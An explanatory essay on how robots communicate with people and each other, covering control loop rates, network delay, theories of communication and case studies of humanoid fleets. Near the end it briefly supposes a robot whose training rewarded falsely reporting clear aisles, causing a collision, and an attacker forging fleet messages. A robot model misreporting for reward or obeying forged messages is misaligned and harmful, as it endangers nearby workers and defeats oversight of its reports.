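# Communication by robots with people and with each other, and the safety questions it raises

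## How a robot senses, decides and exchanges information

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically, with some control of its own. Robots include the jointed arms that weld car bodies, the carts that move shelves around a warehouse, drones, and humanoids, which have legs, arms and roughly human proportions. Robot communication covers the orders people give robots, the ways robots show people what they are about to do, and the plans, observations and learned skills that robots pass to each other. This communication raises safety questions because a robot that acts on a message moves something in the physical world.

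The subject matters more in 2026 than it did a few years ago because companies are putting robots to work in fleets, and because language models (neural networks that learn from large amounts of text) let a robot take orders and reply in ordinary speech. The International Federation of Robotics reported in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* that five million industrial robots were at work in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, with over 600,000 new installations. The federation's first count of humanoids found about 7,000 sold worldwide in 2025 for industrial and professional use, or roughly one for every 86 industrial robots installed, according to the Romanian outlet DCNews in *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja*. Many buyers wanted humanoids as a source of training data, and carmakers that test them usually run fewer than ten, while factories with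 hundreds of them are still only forecast.

Researchers are nevertheless preparing for one. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, October 2026) surveys work on humanoids that exchange information with other robots, shared computers and people. It includes simulated robots that use language models to discuss and agree on which of them goes first through a narrow passage. It also records whether each result came from a physical humanoid, a simulated humanoid, another physical or simulated robot, or an abstract agent with no body. This record is useful because a method tested only on abstract agents has not been shown to work on a robot that must keep its balance.

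### From sensor to motor

Every robot runs some version of the same loop. Sensors take readings, a computer works out what to do, motors carry it out, and the movement changes what the sensors register next. When a humanoid turns its head or leans forward, for example, it changes what its cameras can see and what its hands can reach, so its next decision starts from a different situation. A machine that only replays a recorded motion doesn't adjust to such changes, so it will miss a cup that someone has moved.

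A robot's policy is the rule that turns sensor readings into its next action. Programmers used to write policies by hand, and many still do, but a policy is now usually a neural network that has learned from examples. The examples often come from people steering the robot remotely. *Helix* describes how the humanoid maker Figure collected about 500 hours of such recordings for its model of the same name, then used another model to label each clip with the instruction that would have produced the movement. The network learns from these pairs to produce a movement when given an instruction.

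A policy of this kind is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and words and puts out robot movements. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) describes one in detail. A first network, already trained on images and text from the internet, converts each camera image into 64 lists of numbers and processes them together with the text of the order. A second network takes the result, adds the current positions of the robot's joints, and starts from random numbers, which it refines in four steps into a chunk of 16 successive actions. Computing a chunk takes about 64 milliseconds. The order influences the movement through the numbers inside the networks and is never turned into a list of explicit commands that a person could read.

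The orders can be quite ordinary. The company Figure had two humanoid robots put away groceries together, using prompts such as "Hand the bag of cookies to the robot on your right" for one robot and a matching prompt to receive the bag for the other.

Robots of this sort have much in common with software agents, which are programs that pursue tasks through tools and networks. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) places them in the overlap between classical industrial robots, which have bodies but little autonomy, and agents, which have autonomy but no bodies. The most important difference for communication is that a robot may not be able to stop safely while it waits for a reply. If a server takes two seconds to respond, a software agent can usually sit idle, but a humanoid with one foot in the air has to keep controlling its balance or it may fall.

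### Why planning can wait for a network and balance cannot

The parts of a humanoid run at very different speeds, measured in hertz (cycles per second). In *GR00T N1*, the vision and language network runs at 10 Hz on a data-centre graphics processor and the action network at 120 Hz. Figure's Helix is similarly divided into a language part that runs at 7 to 9 Hz and a policy that turns camera images into movement at 200 Hz. Its successor adds a third layer underneath, which handles balance and joint control at 1,000 Hz, according to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the 1,000 Hz layer to Helix in general, but the first version lacked it and controlled only the upper body. Figure itself reported all the Helix speeds. The Decoder pointed out in *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* that Figure gave no error rates or number of attempts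 for the newer model's kitchen demonstration.

According to *Enabling Remote Whole-Body Control with 5G Edge Computing* (Zhu, Sharma and colleagues, 2020), whole-body controllers typically run at 500 to 1,000 Hz. These programs calculate the forces a legged robot needs to stay upright while it moves.

| Part of the robot | Rate | Time between updates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix, vision and language | 7–9 Hz | 111–143 ms | Figure |
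| GR00T N1, vision and language | 10 Hz | 100 ms | *GR00T N1* |
| GR00T N1, actions | 120 Hz | 8.3 ms | *GR00T N1* |
| Helix, movement from camera images | 200 Hz | 5 ms | Figure |
| Whole-body control of legged robots | 500–1,000 Hz | 1–2 ms | Zhu and colleagues |
| Helix 02, balance and joints | 1,000 Hz | 1 ms | Figure |

The slow and fast parts run at the same time, because if they took turns the fast one would spend most of its time waiting. In Helix, the language part writes its latest result, a single list of numbers, into shared memory whenever it finishes. The fast policy uses that list for 22 to 29 cycles before a new one appears. Figure built the same lag into training, so the fast policy learned to work with slightly outdated guidance. The delay is tolerable because a goal such as "put the bowl on the counter" stays valid for seconds, unlike a measurement of the robot's centre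 of mass.

A network between the parts adds delay. Zhu and colleagues cite delays of more than 40 milliseconds for the 4G networks of 2020. Forty milliseconds is less than half of one planning interval in the table, but it spans forty balance cycles. Newer 5G links can cut the radio part of the delay to 1 or 2 milliseconds, but the high-frequency signals this requires fail when blocked by a wall, a person, foliage or the robot's own metal. A wheeled robot that loses its link can brake and stay where it is. A humanoid needs constant correction even to stand still, and if it loses the link in mid-stride, it may have to take another step before it can stop.

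Sending such computation off the robot saves weight and power. Zhu and colleagues give the example of ANYmal, a four-legged robot with 3 kg of batteries that hold about 650 watt-hours. A high-end graphics processor draws over 250 watts, so it alone would drain them in about two and a half hours. Remote hardware can also be faster. Nguyen and colleagues cite a robot model that runs at 11 Hz on board and 32 Hz on a desktop processor.

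Zhu and colleagues looked for a way to use the remote computer without depending on it. At each moment the controller has to find joint accelerations and contact forces, $y$, that fit the robot's physics and come as close as possible to the motion it is supposed to make. The solution has the form

$$y = A^{\ddagger} b$$

where the matrix $A^{\ddagger}$ depends on the robot's posture and on which limits and contacts currently constrain it, and the vector $b$ contains the feedback, meaning the gap between what the robot should be doing and what it is doing. The matrix is expensive, since the work of preparing it grows with the cube of the number of unknowns, but it changes slowly. The vector goes out of date almost at once, and a small processor can rebuild it in no time. So the server computes $A^{\ddagger}$, the robot computes $b$, and when the network is late the robot multiplies its fresh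 $b$ by the last matrix that arrived.

Nguyen and colleagues report that, in simulation, this raised the longest constant delay a humanoid could tolerate from 40 to 90 milliseconds when it balanced on the spot, and from 3 to 25 milliseconds when it walked. Walking is harder because each footfall abruptly changes the contacts and therefore the matrix. Although their design was meant to use the network, Zhu and colleagues had the robot do all of its own computing, if necessary, in a 100-millisecond window around each planned footfall, when the risk was greatest. This method relies on knowing when the foot will land, so it can fail if the foot makes contact unexpectedly.

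The general rule is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Nguyen and colleagues found only two studies that report humanoid falls under communication delay, and both used simulated humanoids. The second study's results are consistent with the rule. It connected up to 16 simulated humanoids through real radio equipment, and they fell on rough ground when they had to queue for the network's permission to transmit. Physical robots would probably tolerate delay no better. The connection speed a robot needs therefore depends on what is being sent. A new skill can arrive overnight and a new plan within seconds, but the robot should compute balance corrections onboard.

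### Communication, coordination, cooperation and collaboration

People use these words loosely in both research papers and conversation. Nguyen and colleagues define them with examples from a car factory. Suppose two humanoids are carrying a cockpit module, too long and heavy for one, along the assembly line while a worker walks past.

Communication is the exchange of information. The two robots send each other the phase of their gait, the timing of their steps and the forces at their hands, and they may also alert the worker. Communication succeeds when the information reaches the recipient while it is still useful, even if the recipient then acts badly on it. For example, two robots can both receive accurate information that an aisle is free and both walk into it.

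Coordination is meant to prevent that by keeping the actions of several parties compatible. Here the robots need to have the same version of the plan, lift at the same moment, and enter the aisle only when nobody else is in it. Some jobs also have to be done in a certain order. For example, the cockpit has to go in before the steering column. A central computer can impose all this, or the robots can settle it among themselves through bids, priorities or fixed conventions.

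Cooperation means working towards a shared goal. The two carriers cooperate because both are working to get the module to its place. Delivery robots from rival firms could coordinate by taking turns at a doorway, with no common goal beyond avoiding a collision. The survey assumes cooperation throughout and treats compromised or hostile robots separately, as a safety problem.

In collaboration, the parties combine their contributions. One humanoid sets the path, the other adjusts to the forces it senses through the module, and together they move something that neither could move alone. Robots can also combine partial views of a room, different tools, or experience. The same categories apply to a robot's interactions with the worker. Telling her that the load is coming is communication, giving way to her is coordination, and carrying something with her would be collaboration. Nguyen and colleagues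 add a further function, social intelligence, for cases where the robot has to estimate what she intends or expects, or whether she has the authority to redirect it.

One proposed test for telling coordination from collaboration is to remove one robot and ask whether the other can still do its own part. When two robots carry a module together, removing one leaves the module on the floor, so they are collaborating. When two robots work at separate stations and share an aisle, removing one does not stop the other from fitting its parts, so they are only coordinating their use of the aisle.

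The removal test works well when robots hold the same object, but less well on some of the survey's other examples. The survey classes ordering as coordination, yet the robot that attaches the steering column can't do its job if the robots that install cockpits are removed. With shared experience, the mismatch is reversed. When one humanoid finds a wrist position that seats a difficult clip and the whole fleet adopts it, the survey calls this collaboration, although the others could carry on without the discoverer, just less well. The survey's full definition does cover this case, because it includes results that no robot could achieve as effectively alone. The removal test is probably best used as a quick check for physical dependence, which is also where a late message causes harm soonest.

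Nguyen and colleagues write that nobody has tested any of the communication mechanisms they reviewed on a physical humanoid. But they also describe physical humanoids exchanging messages during matches at RoboCup, an international robot soccer competition. Each robot broadcast one packet per second with an estimate of how long it would need to reach the ball, so that the quickest could become the attacker. They classify that study under coordination rather than communication, so their negative finding applies to a narrower set of methods than its wording suggests.

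## What counts as communication

Messages such as the RoboCup broadcasts are hard to classify partly because "communication" has at least four established definitions, from engineering, biology, game theory and philosophy, and even ordinary cases can meet one but not another. If a worker steps back because she hears a robot's motors, the robot has communicated with her by only the loosest definition.

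One example illustrates all four. A humanoid stands at the corner of an aisle and can see whether the aisle is free. A second humanoid, around the corner, can't see the aisle. The first has a lamp that shows green or red, and the second can go ahead or wait.

### Information transfer

The engineering account of communication came out of work on telegraphs and telephones. Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) describes a system with five parts. A source picks a message from a set of possible ones, a transmitter turns it into a signal, a channel carries the signal, and a receiver rebuilds the message for a destination, which can be a "person (or thing)". Shannon set meaning aside because the system has to work for every message in the set.

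That leaves a measure of uncertainty. If the aisle is in state $s$ with probability $p(s)$, its entropy in bits is

$$H(S) = -\sum_s p(s)\log_2 p(s)$$

Entropy is zero when one state is certain and highest when all states are equally likely. Now let $M$ be the colour of the lamp, and let $H(S \mid M)$ be the uncertainty about the aisle that remains, on average, once the second robot has seen the lamp. The mutual information is the difference:

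$$I(S;M) = H(S) - H(S \mid M)$$

Suppose the aisle is free half the time. Then $H(S) = -(\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\log_2\tfrac12) = 1$ bit. If the lamp always shows green for a free aisle and red for a blocked one, no uncertainty remains once the colour is known, so the mutual information is 1 bit.

Errors can reduce the rate of communication by more than the share of symbols they affect. In Shannon's example, a source sends 1,000 binary symbols a second, and 1 in 100 arrives wrong. The rate is 919 bits a second, not 990, because the receiver doesn't know which symbols are wrong. If the noise is so heavy that the symbols received have no connection with those sent, half are still right by chance, but the rate is zero. Similarly, a lamp that flickers at random would match the aisle half the time but be useless as a signal.

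Mutual information measures how much a receiver could learn, whether or not it does learn it and whether or not anyone is sending. If someone swaps the lamp's colours without the second robot knowing, the robot will walk in whenever the aisle is blocked, but the mutual information is still 1 bit. A lamp that always shows green carries zero bits, however closely the robot watches it. Two thermometers in the same room share information, although neither has sent the other anything, and a motor's whirr carries information about an approaching robot just as a horn does. Shannon's five-part system is narrower because it requires a source and a transmitter, but it has no test for distinguishing a transmitter from an object that merely reveals information.

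### Signals, cues and coercion

Biologists needed to separate the horn from the whirr, because animals learn things from each other by accident all the time. John Maynard Smith and David Harper proposed a way to do it in their 2003 book *Animal Signals*, and Thom Scott-Phillips modified it slightly in 2008. Smit (2016), in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, gives the later version. A signal is an act or structure that affects the behaviour of other organisms, that evolved because of those effects, and that works because the response evolved to be affected by it. Information does not appear in the definition at all. Dropping one of the two evolutionary conditions gives a cue or coercion:

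| | Does the act exist because of its effect on the receiver? | Does the response exist because of such acts? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Yes | Yes | A dog's bared teeth in a contest |
| Cue | No | Yes | A predator's height |
| Coercion | Yes | No | A push |

Prey may have evolved to heed a predator's height, even though predators didn't grow tall to frighten anyone. A push is the opposite case, because the pusher wants to move the other party, whose body didn't evolve to topple when pushed.

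A cue can evolve into a signal. A dog has to bare its teeth to bite, so bared teeth were at first a cue that let other dogs see an attack coming. Selection on both attackers and observers then turned baring the teeth into a threat display separate from biting, a process biologists call ritualization. Signals can also evolve from coercion. Female birds that look for red seeds are already drawn to red, and males with red plumage exploit this.

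These histories resolve a chicken-and-egg problem described in *How do communication systems emerge?* (Scott-Phillips, Blythe and colleagues, 2012). A signal depends on a response and the response depends on the signal, so it is hard to see how either could come first. But if one of them already exists for some other reason, the other can evolve to fit it.

Blythe and Scott-Phillips (2014), in *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, turned the definition into a measurement. Their simulated agents, which are software and not robots, search a grid for food, and each carries a light. The number $b$ sets how readily an agent uses its light, and $c$ sets how closely that use depends on the presence of food. Similarly, $m$ sets how readily the agent moves, and $d$ sets how strongly it heads for other agents' lights. The strength of the action is $A = bc$, the strength of the reaction is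 $R = md$, and communication exists when both are close to 1. Lights that mark food perfectly therefore don't count if no other agent follows them. When all four numbers started at zero, communication did not appear in any of 500 runs of 1,000 generations, although it would have helped the agents eat. It was more likely to appear when either the action or the reaction was present from the start, particularly when agents already lit up at food. Researchers have run related experiments with robots.

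The definition may still be too broad. Sperber (2015), in *Key notions in the study of communication*, pointed out that nothing restricts it to communication. When two yeast cells mate, each one's behaviour evolved to fit the other's, so mating would be signalling. Elephant dung would be a cue for the beetles that eat it, and a parasitic plant would be coercing its host. Scott-Phillips replied that an act and a response each have to exist in order to play that particular role, which he suspected would resolve the mating and parasite cases. He saw nothing wrong with calling dung a cue. Sperber was not satisfied, and asked whether dung is also a cue to a plant that grows better in it.

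Sperber seems to have the stronger argument, but the change he suggests is small. Communication works on a receiver's ability to take in and process information, so it has to affect the receiver through what the receiver senses. By this test, the properties by which a beetle recognises dung are cues, but the nourishment it gets from eating the dung is not.

Replacing "evolved" with "designed or trained" extends the account to machines. The horn is a signal because engineers fitted it so that people would hear it and move. The whirr is a cue because it is a by-product of the motors. If the engineers later decide the robot is dangerously quiet and add an artificial hum, the hum is a signal, even if it sounds exactly like the old motors.

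### Signalling games

Neither account so far explains how a particular signal comes to stand for a particular thing. People can agree that green means free only if they already share a language. The philosopher David Lewis addressed this problem in *Convention* (1969) by treating signalling as a game, and *Signals* (Skyrms 2008) sets out the simplest version. The sender sees a randomly chosen state and picks a signal. The receiver sees the signal but not the state, and picks an act. Each state has one right act, and both players score if the receiver picks it.

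The sender's rule $\sigma$ assigns a signal to each state, and the receiver's rule $\rho$ assigns an act to each signal. If $u(s,a)$ is 1 when act $a$ is right for state $s$ and 0 otherwise, both players earn on average

$$\sum_s p(s)\,u\big(s,\rho(\sigma(s))\big)$$

For an aisle that is free half the time, the averages are as follows:

| | Green: go; red: wait | Green: wait; red: go | Always go |
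|---|---|---|---|
| **Free: green; blocked: red** | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| **Free: red; blocked: green** | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| **Always green** | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The rows are the sender's rules and the columns are the receiver's. An equilibrium is a pair of rules where neither player can do better by changing only its own rule. The two pairs with a payoff of 1 are equilibria, which Lewis called signalling systems. They work equally well, so green stands for a free aisle only by convention. The pair in the bottom right corner is also an equilibrium. The sender always shows green and the receiver always goes, so neither gains by changing its rule alone. This is a pooling equilibrium, and its mutual information is zero.

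In the two pairs that earn 0, the lamp carries a full bit about the aisle and a full bit about what the second robot will do, but the second robot always does the wrong thing. Skyrms concludes that successful transmission requires both information and a receiver that acts as it would if it knew the state directly. Under this condition, transmission fails when someone swaps the colours and the robot walks into a blocked aisle, a failure that Shannon's measure does not detect.

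The players don't have to reason, although Lewis had reasoning people in mind. In a learning model that Skyrms describes, the sender has an urn for each state, filled with balls for the two signals, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, filled with balls for the two acts. On every round, each player draws a ball from the relevant urn and sends the signal or performs the act it stands for. If the act is right, each player adds another ball of the same kind to the urn it drew from. Neither knows that it is playing a game, yet it has been proved that with two equally likely states they arrive at a signalling system with probability one.

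The proof covers only a simple case. With three states and only two signals, the players can succeed at most two-thirds of the time, and simulated learners reach that rate by using one signal for two of the states. A robot with a two-colour lamp faces the same problem when its view is obstructed, because it has to show "I can't tell" as either green or red. Unequal probabilities cause a different problem, which Skyrms introduces later in *Signals*. If the aisle is free nine times out of ten, a robot that ignores the lamp and always goes is right 90% of the time. The lamp can add little to that, and a population can evolve to ignore it.

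The game applies to bacteria, monkeys and robots because it doesn't depend on what goes on in the players' minds. It excludes the whirr of a robot's motor, because the robot has no rule for choosing when to make the sound. The simplest form also excludes enemies, because it assumes both players always want the same act. Modelling an attacker who lights the green lamp in front of a blocked aisle requires a game with different payoffs.

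### Speaker's meaning

A philosopher of language would say that all of this leaves out what the sender means. *Meaning* (Grice, 1957) begins with two uses of the word "mean". Spots mean measles, and three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full. If the patient doesn't have measles, the spots didn't mean measles. But the three rings still mean that the bus is full, even if the conductor is mistaken and there are seats left. Grice called the first kind natural meaning and the second non-natural meaning, and asked what the second kind requires.

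He worked towards an answer through examples that don't count as communication. A man leaves someone else's handkerchief at a murder scene so that the detective will suspect its owner. He intends to produce a belief, but he hasn't told the detective anything, and his plan depends on the detective not noticing the intention. So a communicator must also intend the audience to recognise that intention, but this isn't enough either. Herod openly shows Salome the head of John the Baptist to make her believe that John is dead, and he still hasn't told her so, because the head would convince her whatever he intended.

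To reach the last part of his definition, Grice compares showing Mr X a photograph of his wife with another man and showing him a drawing of the same scene. The photograph would make Mr X suspicious even if he found it by accident. The drawing makes him suspicious only if he takes it as an attempt to inform him; otherwise it is just a doodle. So, for Grice, a person means something by an act if he intends it to produce an effect in an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention.

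The same goes for orders. Grice contrasts a policeman who stops a car by standing in its way with one who stops it by waving. Similarly, a humanoid robot that stands in the aisle stops a worker however she interprets it, but one that raises its palm stops her only if she takes the gesture as addressed to her. The raised palm has at least the outward form of the policeman's wave.

Grice's account also requires that recognising the speaker's intention give the audience a reason to respond, rather than merely cause the response. Grice imagined a person who blushes whenever he recognises that a certain grunt is meant to make him blush. He denied that the grunt would mean anything, because recognising the intention only causes the blush. It isn't obvious that a robot whose policy halts it at the word "stop" has a reason for halting in this sense.

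Applied to four cases on a factory floor, the accounts come apart:

| Case | Mutual information | Biological account | Signalling game | Speaker's meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worker hears motors and steps back | Yes | Cue | No | No |
| A robot pushes a worker aside | Yes | Coercion | No | No |
| A robot reports a blocked aisle and another takes a detour | Yes | Signal | Yes | Only if the robot has the right intention |
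| A worker waves a robot back | Yes | Signal | Yes | Only if she relies on the robot to recognise her intention |

The last entry is easy to get wrong. Someone who waves at the sensor of an automatic door wants it to detect movement, not to recognise an intention. A worker may wave at a robot for the same reason.

### The argument that machines only transmit

It is a short step from Grice to the view that machines never communicate at all:

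1. To communicate is to mean something in Grice's sense.
2. Machines have no intentions of that kind.
3. So machines do not communicate. They transmit what people mean.

The first premise excludes bacteria as well as machines, and it excludes birdsong unless we assume that birds intend others to recognize their intentions. Scott-Phillips, in *Meaning in animal and human communication*, argues that the two sides are answering different questions. Grice describes a mechanism, the intentions through which people get a message across, while the biological account describes a function, the reason a signal exists. Birdsong can serve to attract a mate whatever mechanism produces it. We can reserve the word "communication" for Grice's mechanism, but then the first premise is a choice about vocabulary, and we can't conclude anything about robots from it.

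A stronger defence of the premise draws on Scott-Phillips's further claim that human languages are conventional codes, which add expressive power to a kind of communication that already works by expressing and recognising intentions. If so, a robot that talks would be using the code without expressing or recognising intentions. But Smit argues that words have meaning because people follow rules for using them correctly, not because mental acts give them meaning. On that view, a robot that says "clear" in front of a blocked aisle has misused the word, whatever it did or didn't intend. Sperber thinks communication must involve cognition, but only in the receiver. A Monarch butterfly's wings signal to birds that it is poisonous, and the butterfly doesn't need to know this.

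The second premise is closer to what most people have in mind, and it depends on what counts as having an intention. Daniel Dennett argued that one can take an "intentional stance" towards a system, predicting what it will do by working out what a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires would do. One might say, for example, that a chess program attacks the queen because it "wants" to win. For Dennett, a system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in detail this way has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters. Critics object that this standard is too easy to meet, since even a thermostat then seems to want the room warm.

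Even if one accepts Dennett's view, Grice's condition is hard to meet. The sender has to want the audience to recognise what the sender wants, which involves three layers of attitudes, as Dennett himself noted in a 1983 paper on animal behaviour. A RoboCup robot broadcasts its estimate once a second, and we can predict that without attributing such attitudes to it. The case for attributing them would be stronger for a humanoid that noticed a worker had mistaken its raised palm for a greeting and switched to another gesture until she understood. Researchers could test whether the layered description predicts such a robot's behaviour better than a plainer one.

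Research on language models adds another argument for the second premise. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller defined meaning as the relation between linguistic form and communicative intent, and argued that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. They imagined an octopus that taps the undersea cable between two stranded islanders and learns the patterns in their messages well enough to stand in for one of them. When the other is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot give a useful answer because it has never encountered bears or sticks.

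Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, and that text can reveal those relations. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2023 that people can refer to things they have never encountered because they belong to a community whose use of the word traces back to the thing. They argued that the same history might let a language model's words refer to things too. Both replies are about what words mean or refer to, and don't show that the model intends anything by them.

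The octopus argument doesn't fit robots well. Bender and Koller limited their claim to training on form alone, whereas Helix's training paired instructions with movements, so the network has learned to connect the word "bag" with camera images of bags and with the motions that pick them up. But a network can make that connection without having any intention for anyone to recognise. The second premise is therefore probably true of a robot that broadcasts its position every second, but unsettled for one that holds a conversation.

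The word "transmit" in this conclusion is also a problem. A telephone transmits a message that the caller chose, but no person chooses red when the humanoid at the corner lights the red lamp. Engineers chose the code, and the robot's cameras and policy determined which message to send. In Shannon's terms, the robot is both the source of the message and its transmitter. Grice, discussing traffic lights, was willing to say that the change to red meant that the traffic was to stop, but thought it very unnatural to say that somebody, such as the city corporation, meant this by the change. He still felt that there was "some sort of reference to somebody's intentions". That seems right for robots too, provided the intentions are understood to be about the code in general, since a particular message can surprise everyone who designed the code.

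Some communication researchers have reached the same point by considering the human side. In a 2020 research agenda for human–machine communication, Andrea Guzman and Seth Lewis observed that their field had long treated technology as a medium between people. They proposed studying machines as communicators, including how people make sense of a machine in that role, how they relate to it, and how the line between human and machine changes. This doesn't refute the second premise, because people can treat something as a communicator when it has no intentions. But how people treat a machine matters for safety, because a worker who takes a robot's nod as a promise to give way will step in front of it whether or not the robot has intentions.

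### The working definition

The definition used from here on is the functional one, with Sperber's repair. One party communicates with another when three things hold:

- An act or feature of the first affects the second through what the second senses or receives as data.
- That act or feature exists, through design, training or selection, because it has such effects.
- The second party's response also exists, through design, training or selection, because of signals of that kind.

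A response can be internal, such as an update to a map, because much communication isn't aimed at any particular behaviour. A response can also be a bad one. A worker's training in what the lamp colours mean counts in the same way as a robot's training.

A forged message is, strictly, manipulation rather than communication. In the textbook story, the Viceroy butterfly is harmless but has wings like those of the poisonous Monarch, so birds that have evolved to avoid Monarchs avoid it too. Scott-Phillips classes this as coercion, because the birds' response evolved for Monarchs and not for Viceroys, while Sperber prefers to call it manipulation. Similarly, an attacker's false "aisle clear" message to a fleet works only because the robots have a response meant for genuine messages, so manipulation belongs among the risks of communication.

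The functional definition is enough for investigating accidents. An investigator can ask what the first robot sent, whether the message arrived, whether it was still true when the second robot used it, and what the second robot did as a result. None of these questions depends on whether either robot meant anything. To trace an error through a fleet, the investigator repeats them for each robot that passed the error on.

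Lying and blame are different because they depend on what someone intended or knew. Suppose a robot reports that an aisle is clear and another robot runs into a worker there. The first robot may have had a dirty lens. Its training may have rewarded it for reporting clear aisles, because clear aisles kept the fleet moving. Or an employee with a grudge may have altered the message. The collision and the path from message to movement are the same in each case, but only the employee has lied. In the other two cases, any blame depends on what the people who maintained and trained the robot knew or should have known.

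## Borderline cases: shared controllers, watched movements and shared objects

The working definition is easy to apply to a lamp that engineers fitted to show whether an aisle is free, but harder to apply when robots affect each other through their movements, a load they both hold, a mark on the floor or a software update. The second condition, that the act exists because of its effect on the other party, is usually the difficult one, because much of what robots do to each other is a by-product of their work.

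### Two robots make a bed

In May 2026 Figure released a video of two humanoid robots tidying a bedroom in under two minutes. They open doors, hang up clothes, drop rubbish into a pedal bin and make the bed together from opposite sides. According to Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, both run the same learned policy, with "no message passing, no central coordinator", and each infers what the other intends by watching it move.

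Making a bed is a hard task for two robots because a comforter has no fixed shape. Each pull by one robot shifts the fabric that the other is about to grasp, so they can't divide the bed in half and work separately.

The video shows that two robots made a bed at least once. Figure didn't report the number of attempts, the success rate or any test of what each robot was responding to. eWeek's *Figure’s Humanoid Robots Tidy a Bedroom, Hinting at Bigger Home Automation Leap* repeated the claim that the robots exchanged no messages, but attributed it to Figure's blog, so the article isn't independent confirmation.

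Even if the robots exchanged no messages, at least three explanations fit the video. Each robot might predict where its partner will pull next, as Figure claims. It might respond only to the comforter, adjusting when the fabric tightens or slides. Or both might run memorised sequences that stay in step because they started together. To tell these apart, Figure could erase the partner from one robot's camera images but leave the comforter in. If the robots still made the bed, they were probably responding to the fabric. Figure could also start one robot ten seconds late, which would put the robots out of step if they were running memorised sequences.

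Human instructions may also have helped coordinate the robots, as the paired prompts did in Figure's grocery demonstration. Figure doesn't describe the prompts for the bedroom demonstration.

Some designs make a robot's inferences about its partner easier to check. In *Latent Theory of Mind*, each of several robot arms keeps two lists of numbers. One is specific to that arm. Training pushes the other to match across arms, even though their cameras see different things. Each arm also learns to reconstruct its partner's specific list from the common one. Researchers can compare the reconstruction with the real list to measure how much one arm has inferred about the other. Figure describes no comparable component.

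If Figure's account is right, the robots are coordinating through cues rather than communicating. One robot lifts a corner of the comforter to spread it, and its partner uses what it sees. The movement would count as communication if training had shaped it for its effect on the partner. For example, a robot might learn to hold a corner up slightly longer because the partner then finds the opposite corner sooner. Engineers sometimes seek this kind of effect with legible motion, which is movement designed to let an observer tell its goal early.

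Robots could also learn signals that nobody meant to teach them. The first Helix learned from recordings of people steering robots remotely. If two people steered two robots around a bed to produce the new training data, they may have paused or exaggerated their movements to help each other, and a policy that imitates them would have learned those signals too.

### One controller or several parties

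The company Humanoid coordinates its robots in nearly the opposite way. Humanoid's *Introducing KinetIQ*, from February 2026, presents KinetIQ as a single system that controls robots with different bodies. Its top layer assigns robots jobs from a site's management software. Below that, each robot has a reasoning layer that breaks its job into steps, a vision-language-action model that turns each step into target positions for the hands and body, and a controller that reaches those positions without losing balance. Humanoid (2026) reported a demonstration that March in which visitors asked aloud for water or popcorn. The top layer split each request between two wheeled robots and coordinated the handover between them.

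The working definition leaves open what counts as a party, and that determines whether the robots are communicating or are just several bodies under one controller. Taken literally, the definition would apply even inside a single robot, because the list of numbers that Helix's language part passes to its movement part meets all three conditions. A reasonable fix is to count something as a separate party only if it can keep choosing its own actions when its link to the others fails.

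By this standard, some robot teams are one controller with several bodies. Wu, Ogawa and Konno (2016), in *Symmetry position/force hybrid control for cooperative object transportation using multiple humanoid robots*, simulated teams of HRP-2 robots, a Japanese research humanoid, carrying an object. A central controller needs information from every robot and moves them all at the same time. No robot has a plan of its own to fall back on, so the force readings that reach the controller are more like internal sensor signals than messages between robots.

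Humanoid's *KinetIQ* describes a system that gives its robots more independence. The fleet layer handles jobs, locations and dependencies and leaves grasps and trajectories to the robots. Each robot's reasoning layer chooses the steps, watches for signs that progress has stalled, and decides whether to retry, change strategy or pass the problem up. The fleet layer and the robots communicate, because the fleet layer sends goals, the robots send back reports, and engineers designed each to respond to the other's messages. The robots communicate with each other only indirectly, when one robot's report changes what the fleet layer tells another. Humanoid calls the robots "tools" of the fleet layer, but they are still parties to communication in this sense because they can report that they are stuck and ask for help.

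Whether KinetIQ counts as a single controller could depend on where its software runs. Humanoid runs its vision-language-action models both on the robots and in the cloud. If the reasoning and movement models for every robot ran on the same server as the fleet layer, KinetIQ would be much closer to one controller with several bodies. A robot that lost its connection would have little more than its balance controller. A visitor asking for popcorn would notice no difference until the server failed and every robot stopped at once.

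Claims that robots work "without communication" need similar care. Pandit, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multi-Humanoid Pickup and Transport via Decentralized Object-Centric Control*, trained humanoids to carry objects with no messages between them, in simulated teams of up to ten and with two physical robots. But an outside planner tells each robot where to hold the object, how the object should move, and when to be active or idle. If the object should travel at velocity $v$ while turning at rate $\omega$, a robot that holds it at offset $p^{(r)}$ from its reference point receives the command

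$$v^{(r)} = v + \omega \times p^{(r)}$$

The robot at the far end of a turning beam gets a higher speed than one near the pivot. In a handover, the planner activates the receiving robot, waits for it to make contact, and then switches the releasing robot to idle. The robots never send each other messages, but much of their coordination depends on messages from the planner.

### Forces through a shared object

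An earlier experiment with two physical HRP-2 robots had no central controller. In *Cooperative object transportation by multiple humanoid robots* (Wu, Uchiyama and Konno, 2011), a person operated the leader, and the follower was programmed to react to the forces at its hands. When the leader walked, the object pulled on the follower, whose arms gave way. The follower then adjusted its footsteps to return its hands to their original position relative to its body. Nguyen and colleagues report that the forces generally stayed below 7 newtons, about the weight of 700 grams, but that the hands kept oscillating and the robots walked only forwards and backwards.

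The simulation study by Wu and colleagues includes a helpful way to describe these forces. Along a single direction, if the robots apply forces $f_1$ and $f_2$ to the object, the forces combine into an external and an internal part:

$$f_{\text{ext}} = f_1 + f_2 \qquad f_{\text{int}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(f_1 - f_2)$$

The external force moves the object, while the internal force stretches or squeezes it. If the leader pulls forwards with 5 newtons and the follower, not yet moving, holds back with 5, the external force is zero and the internal force is 5 newtons. The follower can tell from this strain that the leader has set off.

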